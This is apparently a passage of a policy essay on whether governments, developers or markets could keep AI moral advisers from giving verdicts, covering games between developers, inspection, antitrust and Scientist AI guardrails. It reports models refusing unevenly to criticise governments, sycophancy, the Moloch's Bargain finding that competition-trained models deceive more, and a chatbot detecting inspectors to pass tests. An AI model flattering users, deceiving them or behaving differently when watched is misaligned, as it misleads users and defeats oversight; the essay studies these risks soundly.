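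Silence is also unlikely to be neutral. If current policy discounts future deaths and no adviser may criticise discounting, the rule favours that policy. And hardly anyone would want a chatbot that could not say slavery was wrong, so legislators would have to list the questions they considered settled and exempt them from the rule. In many countries, a list drawn up in 1800 would have treated slavery as a question on which reasonable people differed, and an adviser that obeyed it would not have helped anyone trying to see past the opinions of the time. This seems to me the most serious objection to the public rule, because a long reflection is supposed to find such mistakes.

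Restrictions on chatbots may also affect people who are not legally subject to them. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes a study by the Meta Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The board put seven kinds of politically critical request to ten leading models on behalf of a user in Australia. The models were much more likely to criticise authorities in countries that permit criticism, such as Chile and Japan, than in countries that punish it, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. Claude would write a pamphlet against President Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand. An Australian who wanted to protest in Brisbane against the Saudi government would therefore get less help than one protesting against the British government.

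The board could not determine why, but suggested that the models had absorbed a bias from their training data or that companies had weighed the legal risks. The study therefore doesn't prove that any government's law caused the refusals. But if models trained largely in free countries already refuse unevenly, a law against moral verdicts in one large market could easily affect answers elsewhere, because a developer may find it cheaper to train one cautious model for all markets than to train two. The two aims can also be close, as in China's rules, where the article that forbids emotional manipulation also forbids content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", officials' term for unwelcome accounts of the Communist Party's past.

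The objection is much weaker against a rule for the assembly's own adviser. A government silences nobody when it limits what its own adviser says, just as when it sets conditions for the models it buys. Forbidding members to consult other advisers is harder to justify because it limits what they may hear, but they have accepted public office, and the rule stops applying to them when they leave.

### What juries may hear

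For centuries, courts have limited what jurors hear, and few people call it censorship. Jurors must decide on the evidence presented in the courtroom, and the judge may exclude even true and relevant evidence if it would unfairly prejudice them. Since 2015, it has been a crime in England and Wales for a juror to research the case during the trial, with a maximum sentence of two years. Even before that, in 2012, Theodora Dallas received six months in prison for looking up a defendant online and telling other jurors that he had once been accused of rape. The court found out because another juror reported her. Members of an assembly could watch each other in the same way, though a borrowed argument is much harder to spot than a fact that nobody mentioned in court.

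American federal courts already bar expert advisers from giving a verdict on one question. Since 1984, experts in criminal trials have not been allowed to give an opinion on whether the defendant had the state of mind that the crime requires, because Congress wanted to leave that question to the jury. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), a woman said she had not known about the methamphetamine that border officers found hidden in her car doors. A federal agent testified that most drivers who carry drugs across the border do know. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that his testimony was allowed because it was about most drivers and not about her.

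The assembly's rule would probably fail in the same way. An adviser could explain that most arguments for discounting fail and leave members to draw the conclusion, while complying with the rule as fully as the agent did.

Telling people to ignore what they have heard does not work very well either. In 2006, Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies of mock jurors and found that inadmissible evidence still influenced verdicts after a judge told jurors to disregard it. An assembly should therefore put more effort into preventing outside advice than into asking members to discount it afterwards.

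The comparison with juries is weaker than it first seems. A juror gives up outside information for a few days or weeks to protect a defendant who may lose his liberty, whereas an assembly member might have to give up moral advice for a year with no defendant to protect. Courts also let each side's lawyer argue for a verdict as forcefully as possible, because the other side can answer in front of the same jurors. They forbid private advice that nobody can answer. An assembly that followed their example closely would ban the phones, but it might well let one AI make the whole case for discounting future deaths, provided that another made the case against and every member heard both.

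## Could developers or states agree to keep advisers restricted?

No one can impose a restriction on all rival developers and governments the way a judge can ban private advice in a courtroom, so a restriction covering all of them would have to rest partly on agreement. Whether they would keep the agreement depends on what each could gain by breaking it.

### Two versions of the choice

Suppose two developers sell moral advisers, and each decides whether to restrict its own. If both restrict, each gets a score of 3, which includes its profits and anything else it cares about. If neither does, each gets 1. A developer that restricts alone loses customers and gets 0. The outcome depends on whether a developer that sells verdicts while the other restricts gets 4 or 2.

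| A developer's payoff | If the other restricts | If the other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It restricts | 3 | 0 |
| It doesn't (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| It doesn't (Stag Hunt) | 2 | 1 |

When the payoff for dropping the restriction alone is 4, the developers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gains 1 by dropping the restriction whatever the other does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other keeps the restriction, and 1 instead of 0 if the other drops it. Both therefore drop it and get 1, although both would have got 3 by keeping it.

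If the payoff for not restricting while the other developer restricts is 2, the two are in a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each developer then does best by matching the other. If a developer thinks the other will restrict with probability q, its expected payoff is 3q from restricting and 2q + (1 − q) = q + 1 from not restricting, so restricting is better when q is above one half.

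In a Stag Hunt, an agreement only has to convince each developer that the other will restrict its adviser. Reassurance isn't enough in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the agreement needs a penalty. If the penalty is F and inspectors detect a breach with probability d, the expected penalty for cheating is dF. A developer gains 1 by cheating, so the restriction holds if dF is at least 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if inspectors catch half of all breaches. If they catch one in 50, the penalty has to be 50, which is 25 times what each developer gains from the agreement. Smaller penalties still help in a Stag Hunt. If dF is 0.5, a developer will restrict its adviser if it thinks there is at least a one in four chance that the other will too.

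Developers also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each restricts its advisers until it discovers that the other has stopped, and then never restricts them again. Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma without fines, neither gains by cheating if profits at the time of discovery count for at least a third as much as profits today. An established company would normally value next year's profits at far more than a third of this year's, but a company that expects the next model to settle the race might not. This deterrent also depends on detection, since an undiscovered breach brings no retaliation.

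*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that affect whether developers cooperate, and each corresponds to a number in these games. Developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more (a higher q), gain more from joint restraint (the 3), lose less by restricting alone (the 0), gain less by dropping restrictions while others keep them (the 4 or the 2), or expect a worse result if nobody restricts (the 1). The paper is about investment in safety, and its recommendations include joint research and opening AI development to outside oversight. It also warns that real agreements are less clear-cut than the games, since a company may not be able to tell whether its rival has broken unclear terms.

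Trust is harder to sustain among more developers. Suppose a single defector spoils the result for everyone, and a developer thinks each of the others is 90% likely to restrict its advisers. The chance that all the others do is 59% if there are five of them, which is enough to justify restricting in a Stag Hunt, but 35% if there are ten, which is too low.

### Which game moral advice resembles

Whether developers could agree to keep advisers restricted depends on what users ask about. They hardly need an agreement to keep chatbots from telling people how to vote, since neutrality already suits them. Advice about personal quarrels is closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma. If every other chatbot declined to say who was right, one that took the user's side would probably attract many people like those who preferred the flattering chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

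On the assembly's question about future deaths, developers seem to be in something more like a Stag Hunt, in which each does best to keep an agreement if the others do. Few people choose a subscription for its views on discounting, and a company that alone steered a public assembly would get all the blame. But the assembly's factions may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma over the same question. If one side leaves its phones at home, the other can win the vote by using an unrestricted adviser to write its speeches. An agreement among developers could therefore be fairly stable while the assembly members it was meant to protect looked for a way round it.

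Governments too may be in a Stag Hunt while they are only reflecting, but probably not once they compete to spread their answers.

The payoff of 0 for a developer that restricts alone may also be too low, because some customers may want a restricted adviser's protection even when a rival sells verdicts. Suppose the payoff is 1.5 instead. In the Stag Hunt, restricting is then better whatever the other developer does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the other payoffs unchanged, each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so the likely result is one restricted adviser and one unrestricted. As Askell and colleagues note, trust backfires in such games, because a developer that is sure its rival will restrict has more reason not to.

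### What inspectors would have to check

Output restrictions are easier to check than most rules about AI because outsiders can test a public chatbot by talking to it. Suppose inspectors ask 300 moral questions through ordinary accounts. If 1% of answers break the rule, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If 0.1% do, their chance is about 26%, and they need roughly 3,000 questions to get back to 95%.

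A developer could defeat these tests by identifying the inspectors. Volkswagen did something similar with software that detected when its diesel cars were being tested for emissions and reduced their pollution during the test. Even an honest developer's chatbot might treat a new account differently from a member whose worries it remembers from a year of conversations.

The wording of the restriction also affects how easily it can be enforced. A simple program can check that every answer is a single number, but inspectors would sometimes disagree about whether a paragraph implies a verdict, and a thousand answers that each comply could still favour one side when taken together. Negotiators might therefore choose a crude rule they can enforce over a subtler one that would protect people better.

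Inspectors need access to a company to learn how it trained its model or whether some customers get a different version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would have the same continuing access as employees and would check safety commitments and examine how companies train their models. Anthropic promised to admit them without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops. These evaluators could also compare the instructions a company publishes for its moral adviser with the ones it uses.

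Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. In the model's terms, embedded evaluators raise d but leave F close to zero. Askell and colleagues give this objection some support. They contrast the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, generally considered fairly successful, with a weaker programme in the chemical industry. The nuclear programme may have done better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions. Amodei's November legislative proposals would require embedded evaluators by law, which could supply the missing penalty.

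Sampling and embedded evaluators would reveal little about private use. An inspector can establish what a company sells, but not what a minister asks on her own phone or what a faction runs on a downloaded model. If inspectors would catch 1% of such breaches, the penalty in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to be 100 to deter them. An agreement could therefore restrict the advisers companies offer the public far more easily than the advice people receive.

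### The antitrust problem

American developers would also have to make their agreement lawful. Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to give customers less, and an agreement to withhold moral verdicts would do that fairly directly.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini raised a similar complaint on 18 September 2026, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The alleged agreement was made largely in public. Amodei, whose company had already abandoned its promise to pause alone, published his essay on 12 September, and leaders of the other three companies endorsed his proposals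 the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Developers in a Stag Hunt may need only public announcements to convince each other that they will all hold back, but the plaintiffs treat such announcements as evidence of an illegal deal.

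Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety, though he didn't think officials needed to take part in them. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said companies didn't have to wait for legislation or an exemption to start work. The two positions are partly compatible. OpenAI can admit outside evaluators without consulting anyone, but a joint limit on the speed of development or a joint rule against verdicts would be an agreement between competitors.

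Senator Josh Hawley opposed the request for a waiver, saying there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption, although other senators had tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that a few commercially aligned companies in one country should not write the rules for everyone. His objection applies strongly to moral advice, because the same companies would decide which questions a chatbot must leave open.

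For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from regulators would help. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. The Chamber published a selection of anonymous replies, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a poll.

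One of those arguments is a serious problem for a pact on moral advice. A respondent cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' claim that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. According to the respondent, the case arguably prevents regulators from excusing harm to competition because of a benefit unrelated to competition. Developers who agreed to withhold verdicts would be claiming such a benefit, the independence of their users' moral judgement. They would also take away something subscribers already have, whereas a slowdown only delays improvements.

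Developers may have legally safer ways to cooperate. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. One of the Chamber's respondents recommended a standard-setting organisation. Such a body could define a "no verdicts" adviser and let each company decide whether to offer one. The assembly could also put the rule in its own contract with each supplier, so the suppliers would not need to agree with one another.

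### What the United States and China have agreed

Antitrust law doesn't stop governments from making agreements with each other, but the American and Chinese governments have promised very little that would restrict an adviser. In 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and in 2024 their presidents issued a statement on nuclear weapons. Axios reported that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

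Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

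A shared commitment to human control doesn't limit what an adviser may say, and neither do national rules that leave the final decision to a human. The commitment is also too vague for either government to accuse the other of breaking it, which is the problem Askell and colleagues identified with unclear agreements. The dialogue could still be useful if it gives officials practice in negotiating a more exact agreement.

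Amodei's essay ranks possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. Huamani and Chan report that he considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still, and he compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. He thinks an agreement to substantially slow AI development as a whole would be the hardest. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the same reporters that the coordination a slowdown requires is "highly unrealistic" at present.

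A restriction on moral advisers would fall at one end of such a ranking for public chatbots and at the other for the advisers leaders use. Each government could test the other's public chatbots from abroad, so a promise not to let them argue for one side of a moral question would be fairly easy to monitor. Governments would also give up little strategic advantage by keeping that promise, unless they wanted their chatbots to spread their values. A promise about the advice leaders receive would be much harder to verify, because a government can't monitor a foreign president's conversations with an AI as it could count missile silos by satellite during the Cold War.

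### Hanson's objection

A civilisation-wide reflection, in which humanity puts off irreversible changes until it has thought them through, would need far more agreement than any of this. The economist Robin Hanson considers that a decisive objection (Hanson 2021, *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*). He argues that many irreversible changes come from small choices that people make separately but in the same direction, and that within a few decades these can add up to a change that is impractical to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and he thinks the result would deserve to be called "world government".

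Hanson also doubts that the reflection would end. People would get used to a world that changed little and talked constantly about values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. He quotes Felix Stocker, who doubts that humanity could eliminate the risk of extinction without first making major, irreversible decisions. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the reflection is supposed to settle those decisions. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting material progress could make people worse at moral reasoning, so the delay might defeat its own purpose.

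Hanson quotes a partial reply from Ord's book. Ord guesses that humanity could best secure its survival with the smallest set of binding international rules that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He also wants humanity to reflect before taking bold steps that could lock in much of the future, such as redesigning human biology. These steps make a shorter list than all the changes that would be hard to reverse. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. The two disagree mainly about whether a short list would be enough, since the ordinary changes it leaves out could transform people's values before they finish reflecting. Others, including Christiano, have looked for ways to protect deliberation without a pause.

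Hanson's objection is stronger against a worldwide restriction on advisers than against a short list of forbidden steps. A project to settle another star system would be hard to hide, but a person can get a moral verdict from a downloaded model at home. To stop this, an authority would have to monitor people's computers, perhaps with another AI that read their conversations and reported any verdicts. People who knew about the monitoring might avoid asking about unpopular moral views, so the restriction would discourage some of the reflection it was meant to protect.

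A reflection could avoid this by requiring restricted advisers only in certain places. Several countries might each convene an assembly like the one of 100 members, supervise it closely, and compare conclusions with the others before taking an irreversible step. Only a few governments would need to agree, and the restriction would apply to only a few hundred people. Everyone else could still consult any adviser, and would probably ask an unrestricted one about the assemblies' conclusions.

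## Could a restricted adviser be made attractive enough to be chosen?

Laws and agreements would matter much less if people preferred a restricted adviser anyway. Such an adviser has fewer ways to steer them, which is valuable, but that benefit is invisible to a customer who sees that an unrestricted rival's answer is longer and friendlier.

### Why trustworthy advice is hard to sell

A driver whose mechanic replaces a part may never learn whether the old one was faulty. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called such repairs "credence goods", because the buyer has to take their quality on trust even after the work is done. Moral advice is an extreme case because, as MacAskill observed, people get no empirical feedback on moral mistakes.

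George Akerlof showed in 1970, using the example of used cars, that bad products can drive good ones out of a market when buyers can't tell them apart. Suppose half of all moral advisers are trustworthy and worth $20 a month to a user, and the other half flatter her and are worth $10. If she can't tell which kind she is getting, she will pay at most $15. If a trustworthy adviser costs $16 a month to provide, its maker loses money and leaves the market, even though users would have paid $20 for an adviser they knew was trustworthy.

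Users judge answers by what they can see, which favours rich answers. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people had more confidence in a language model's answer when its explanation was longer, even if the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it keeps users engaged.

Competition may even make advisers less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales simulation, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Real customers might be easier or harder to fool than simulated ones.

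People who notice the problem may give up on AI advice instead of looking for a better adviser. Some Reddit users Noshin and colleagues studied believed companies made their chatbots flattering on purpose, to keep people using them. Others had stopped using AI for emotional matters altogether. Forethought points out that an early but flawed tool can also keep its lead because people have come to trust it, and general chatbots have a head start of several years.

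### Certification

An outside body could vouch for what customers can't check. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed requiring AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Some institutions would test systems before release and certify those that passed, and others would judge complaints afterwards.

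A truthful adviser can still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention, but Evans and colleagues suggest that users could ask it follow-up questions. A member who has read how much a 3% discount rate reduces the weight given to a future death might ask, "Would I find that figure misleading if I studied the subject for a week?" An adviser limited to facts could answer, because the question is about her likely reaction, not about what is right. But she would have to take the answer on trust, so a rule allowing only independently checkable claims would exclude it.

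Researchers have since built many of the tests but few of the institutions. TruthfulQA, which Evans helped create in 2021, contains 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The best model at the time answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. MASK, a benchmark from 2025, elicits a model's beliefs and then pressures it to contradict them. In its tests, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, but it covers how a company manages its AI, not whether the AI's answers are true.

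In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who heads AI research at KPMG Canada, says people trust a bridge because an engineer stamped the drawings and inspectors keep checking it. He says AI has no equivalent yet.

Certification could suit a restricted adviser better than an unrestricted one, because an inspector can test whether an adviser gives verdicts without having to decide whether the verdicts are right. Kosher food shows that people will buy products certified as following restrictions. Customers can't taste whether a factory followed the rules, so private agencies inspect it and license their symbol for the packet. According to Timothy Lytton's *Kosher* (2013), most of the Americans who look for that symbol are not religious Jews. But choosing a certified adviser is a bigger sacrifice, because the user has to go without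 verdicts, while a kosher biscuit tastes much like any other.

### Loyalty and control

The law could require advisers to put their users' interests first, as it already requires of lawyers and trustees. In 2016 Jack Balkin of Yale argued for treating companies that hold people's personal data as "information fiduciaries", with similar duties. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, who profit when users stay longer and reveal more.

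Such duties seem to help in finance, where results are measurable. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared American financial advisers near state borders where only the brokers on one side owed clients this duty. They estimated that the duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. Moral advice has no measurable return, so a court would struggle to recognise disloyalty without direct evidence, such as an instruction to keep users talking.

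A duty of loyalty also wouldn't stop an adviser from giving verdicts. Clients usually want their lawyer's frank opinion, and a lawyer who withheld it might be failing them. If the law made the adviser on a member's phone loyal to her, she would have less reason to use the official one.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, would rely on user control more than on duties. They expect that, by default, the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media will also control the AI agents that act for people online. An agent that has learned about a user for years will be hard to leave, and if it browses for her, it can reshape what she believes and wants. They propose "agent advocates", which would run on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud and answer only to her. To make these possible, they call for public access to computing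 power and independent models, open technical standards, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

Open standards would help a restricted adviser reach people. A member's own agent could send it the factual part of each question, so she could get its figures without leaving her familiar assistant. But a user who controls her adviser can lift its restrictions. She might restrict it to figures for months and then ask it for a speech the night before the vote, and her colleagues would have no way of knowing.

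### Tools that expose persuasion

Other tools would leave the adviser unrestricted and show users what it is doing. Forethought describes "rhetoric highlighting", which would flag persuasive but potentially misleading language as people read it. Others would display the track record of whoever made a claim, trace the claim to its source, or compare AI systems on "epistemic virtue", roughly their honesty and care with evidence.

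A highlighter could mark the sentence in which the phone reminded the member of her grandchildren, and she might then notice that it appealed to her feelings rather than making an argument about discounting. Omissions would be harder to flag because there would be no text to mark. Forethought expects politicians to respond to such tools with subtler language, but thinks removing the crude kind would still be a large improvement.

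Track records would help a restricted adviser more directly. If it had predicted the costs of 200 policies and come close on most of them, members would have a reason to trust its next figure. But an unrestricted rival could build the same record on facts, and members might then trust its moral verdicts too, although nobody can score those. A fair display would have to separate the factual record from the moral verdicts, for example by leaving the space beside every verdict blank.

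Forethought also warns that people can trust such tools too much, because it is often unclear what a good one would look like. A biased highlighter could steer members by flagging only one side's rhetoric.

### Scientist AI as a check

Buyers might also want a restricted system as a check on an unrestricted one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this use for Scientist AI, along with speeding up research and helping to build more capable AI safely. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop Scientist AI.

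The core of the design is a "Predictor", which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the Predictor might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Two features of its training are meant to keep it honest. LawZero would label most human writing in the training data as something a particular person said, so that the Predictor learns to explain why people make claims without assuming the claims are true or imitating the speaker. The training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone reads its answers, which gives it no incentive to please or manipulate people. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle removed the same incentive in a different way.

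A separate program decides whether to release each answer. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor might give a probability of 55%. The program then has the Predictor estimate how likely harm would be if the user saw that number and if the user saw nothing. If the difference is too large, the user gets only "noprediction".

Scientist AI would therefore be about as restricted as an adviser can be, although a component called the Explainer could list the statements behind a probability. Scientist AI would not settle the assembly's question. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats moral claims in the training data as things people have said, and does not guarantee that the system would arrive at moral truth. The system could estimate how many deaths a policy would prevent,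 or whether an act would violate a given principle.

The restricted adviser could act as a check by reading the phone's replies before the member did. It might block any reply that it estimated had a high chance of changing her mind in a way she would reject after hearing the other side. The 2025 proposal suggested withholding predictions that would improperly influence an election. The assembly would still have to define improper influence, which is about as hard as deciding what "implies" a verdict. Members would also have to route their phones through the check, and those who most wanted a persuasive speech would have the least reason to do so.

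The 2026 paper's main result is that the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most R × C. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those that fit the training data equally well, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they have not measured either for a real system. The result covers harms that require many coordinated errors, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

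LawZero's progress has been steady but modest. The organization started in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). By July 2026 it had about 40 staff, and that month LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

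Whether Scientist AI could compete is much less certain. LawZero claims in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but the paper itself makes competitive performance depend on separate assumptions. It also lists requirements for labelling the training data without supplying a finished method for meeting them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts to make AI safe by design either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the way developers train leading models. LawZero may therefore be unable to use much of what its far richer rivals have learned.

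Customers would buy a guardrail to use with a chatbot, so it doesn't have to beat the chatbot at conversation. LawZero's managers told Patriquin that a guardrail would be their first goal, and that they might work with developers such as Cohere. Businesses have a reason to pay for one, since major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI. Assembly members don't face such losses, so they would probably get a guardrail only if the assembly bought it for them. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president, said his staff would celebrate even if rival models became so safe that nobody bought theirs.

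### Several advisers that want different things

A user might consult several untrustworthy advisers instead of finding a trustworthy one. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) work out when this would serve her equally well.

In their model, a user called Alice must choose an action without knowing some fact about the world. Several AI advisers, all called Bob, have information about it, and each wants her to choose whatever suits its developer. Each Bob commits in advance to a rule for how it will converse, much as a company fixes a model before releasing it. Alice learns the rules, talks to all the Bobs and takes the action that seems best to her. The researchers ask how well she does in a Nash equilibrium, where no Bob could do better by changing only its own rule.

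The main condition concerns the players' utility functions, which record how much each of them values every possible outcome. Some weighted average of the Bobs' utilities has to come close to Alice's. In mathematical terms, her utility must lie near the "convex hull" of theirs. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

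for every action a and every state of the world y. Here U₁ to Uₖ are the Bobs' utilities, u is Alice's, and ε is the largest remaining error.

Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's objective combines patients' recovery with sales of its sponsor's drug. Because one company's sales come at the expense of the others, the biases cancel out if every company sponsors a model, and the average of the models' objectives matches the doctor's.

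If the condition holds and a perfectly aligned adviser could have shown Alice the best action, then in equilibrium she gets at least what that adviser would have given her, minus 2ε. Suppose she were getting less. Any Bob could then raise her utility by more than 2ε by switching to the rule that helps her most. The weighted average of the Bobs' utilities follows hers to within ε before and after the switch, so it would rise too. At least one Bob would therefore gain by switching, so this could not be an equilibrium.

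The paper's example with two advisers is a trial. The judge puts the probability that the defendant is guilty at two-thirds, and both lawyers know the truth.

| Outcome | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicts a guilty defendant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convicts an innocent defendant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquits a guilty defendant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquits an innocent defendant | 2 | 0 | 2 |

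With no advice, the judge convicts and expects a payoff of 2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3, or 5/3. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge already intends to convict, and the defence lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. That report is right half the time, which is just enough for the judge to acquit. Her expected payoff is still 5/3, so the two biased advisers do not help her.

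But the prosecutor now expects only 2/3, and could get 4/3 by telling the judge the truth. The lawyers' payoffs always add up to the judge's, so whenever she expects less than 2, at least one of them would gain by revealing everything. In equilibrium she therefore learns the truth and gets 2.

The researchers also tested whether real models meet the condition. They had one AI model play an ordinary person and score 1,000 ethical scenarios, then created 100 imperfect copies by rewording its instructions. The best weighted combination of the copies had about 52% less error than the best single copy. For film ratings, where the target came from real viewers, the reduction was over 70%. A simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single model. In survey data, combinations of up to nine models matched individual people's opinions better than any single model did.

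In a final set of simulations, with five or six advisers and a single message from each, Alice never did worse than the theory predicted. Going from one adviser to two usually helped her considerably. These experiments support the mathematics, but none involved a person talking to competing chatbots.

### What a persuasive adviser would do to the guarantee

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that Alice has to draw the right conclusions from what she hears. The Bobs can hide facts from her, but they can't charm her, exhaust her or change what she wants. A moral adviser may change what a person wants. If the phone persuades a member to care more about people in 500 years, her utility function has changed, and the guarantee no longer determines whether to judge the result by her old values or her new ones.

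The paper also considers an Alice who isn't perfectly rational: she reports her beliefs honestly but sometimes picks a worse option. The guarantee then holds only if, among other conditions, the conversation lasts long enough. By the paper's formulas, she would need about 60 trillion rounds to be 90% sure of estimating the value of two options to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations might converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

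In another version, Alice tries out all the Bobs and then contracts with the best one, as an employer might. The guarantee holds here without any assumption about how much the advisers could teach her, but she must be able to tell which adviser serves her best, which buyers of a credence good can't do.

Consulting several advisers doesn't correct a bias they all share. If every drug company would rather sell something than nothing, consulting all of their models won't help a doctor decide whether to prescribe a drug at all. Chatbot developers likewise all want users to come back, so a member who consults five chatbots may get flattery from all of them.

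*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users with different values. It proves that, under a similar condition on the market as a whole, every user can get the benefits of a fully aligned model if companies can tailor their models to each user. But personalisation could also hurt, because the information an adviser needs to serve a member's values also lets it choose the arguments that will persuade her.

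Some evidence suggests that opposing persuaders can help people reach the right answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help, and training the models to be more persuasive tended to make judges more accurate. However, the questions had right answers, and the debaters could quote passages that a program had checked against the story.

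This lends some support to the courtroom arrangement, where two unrestricted advisers would argue opposite sides in front of the whole assembly. Members would then hear the arguments they now look for on their phones. It would work best if members could check the facts each side relied on, so the restricted adviser might keep a smaller role supplying figures to both sides.

### The rush to Claude in early 2026

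Customers sometimes reward a company for a restriction. When Anthropic lost its military work in February 2026 over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI made a deal instead, many people switched apps. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT nearly four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. By the same estimates, Claude's American downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday. Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store that Saturday, up from 124th a month earlier.

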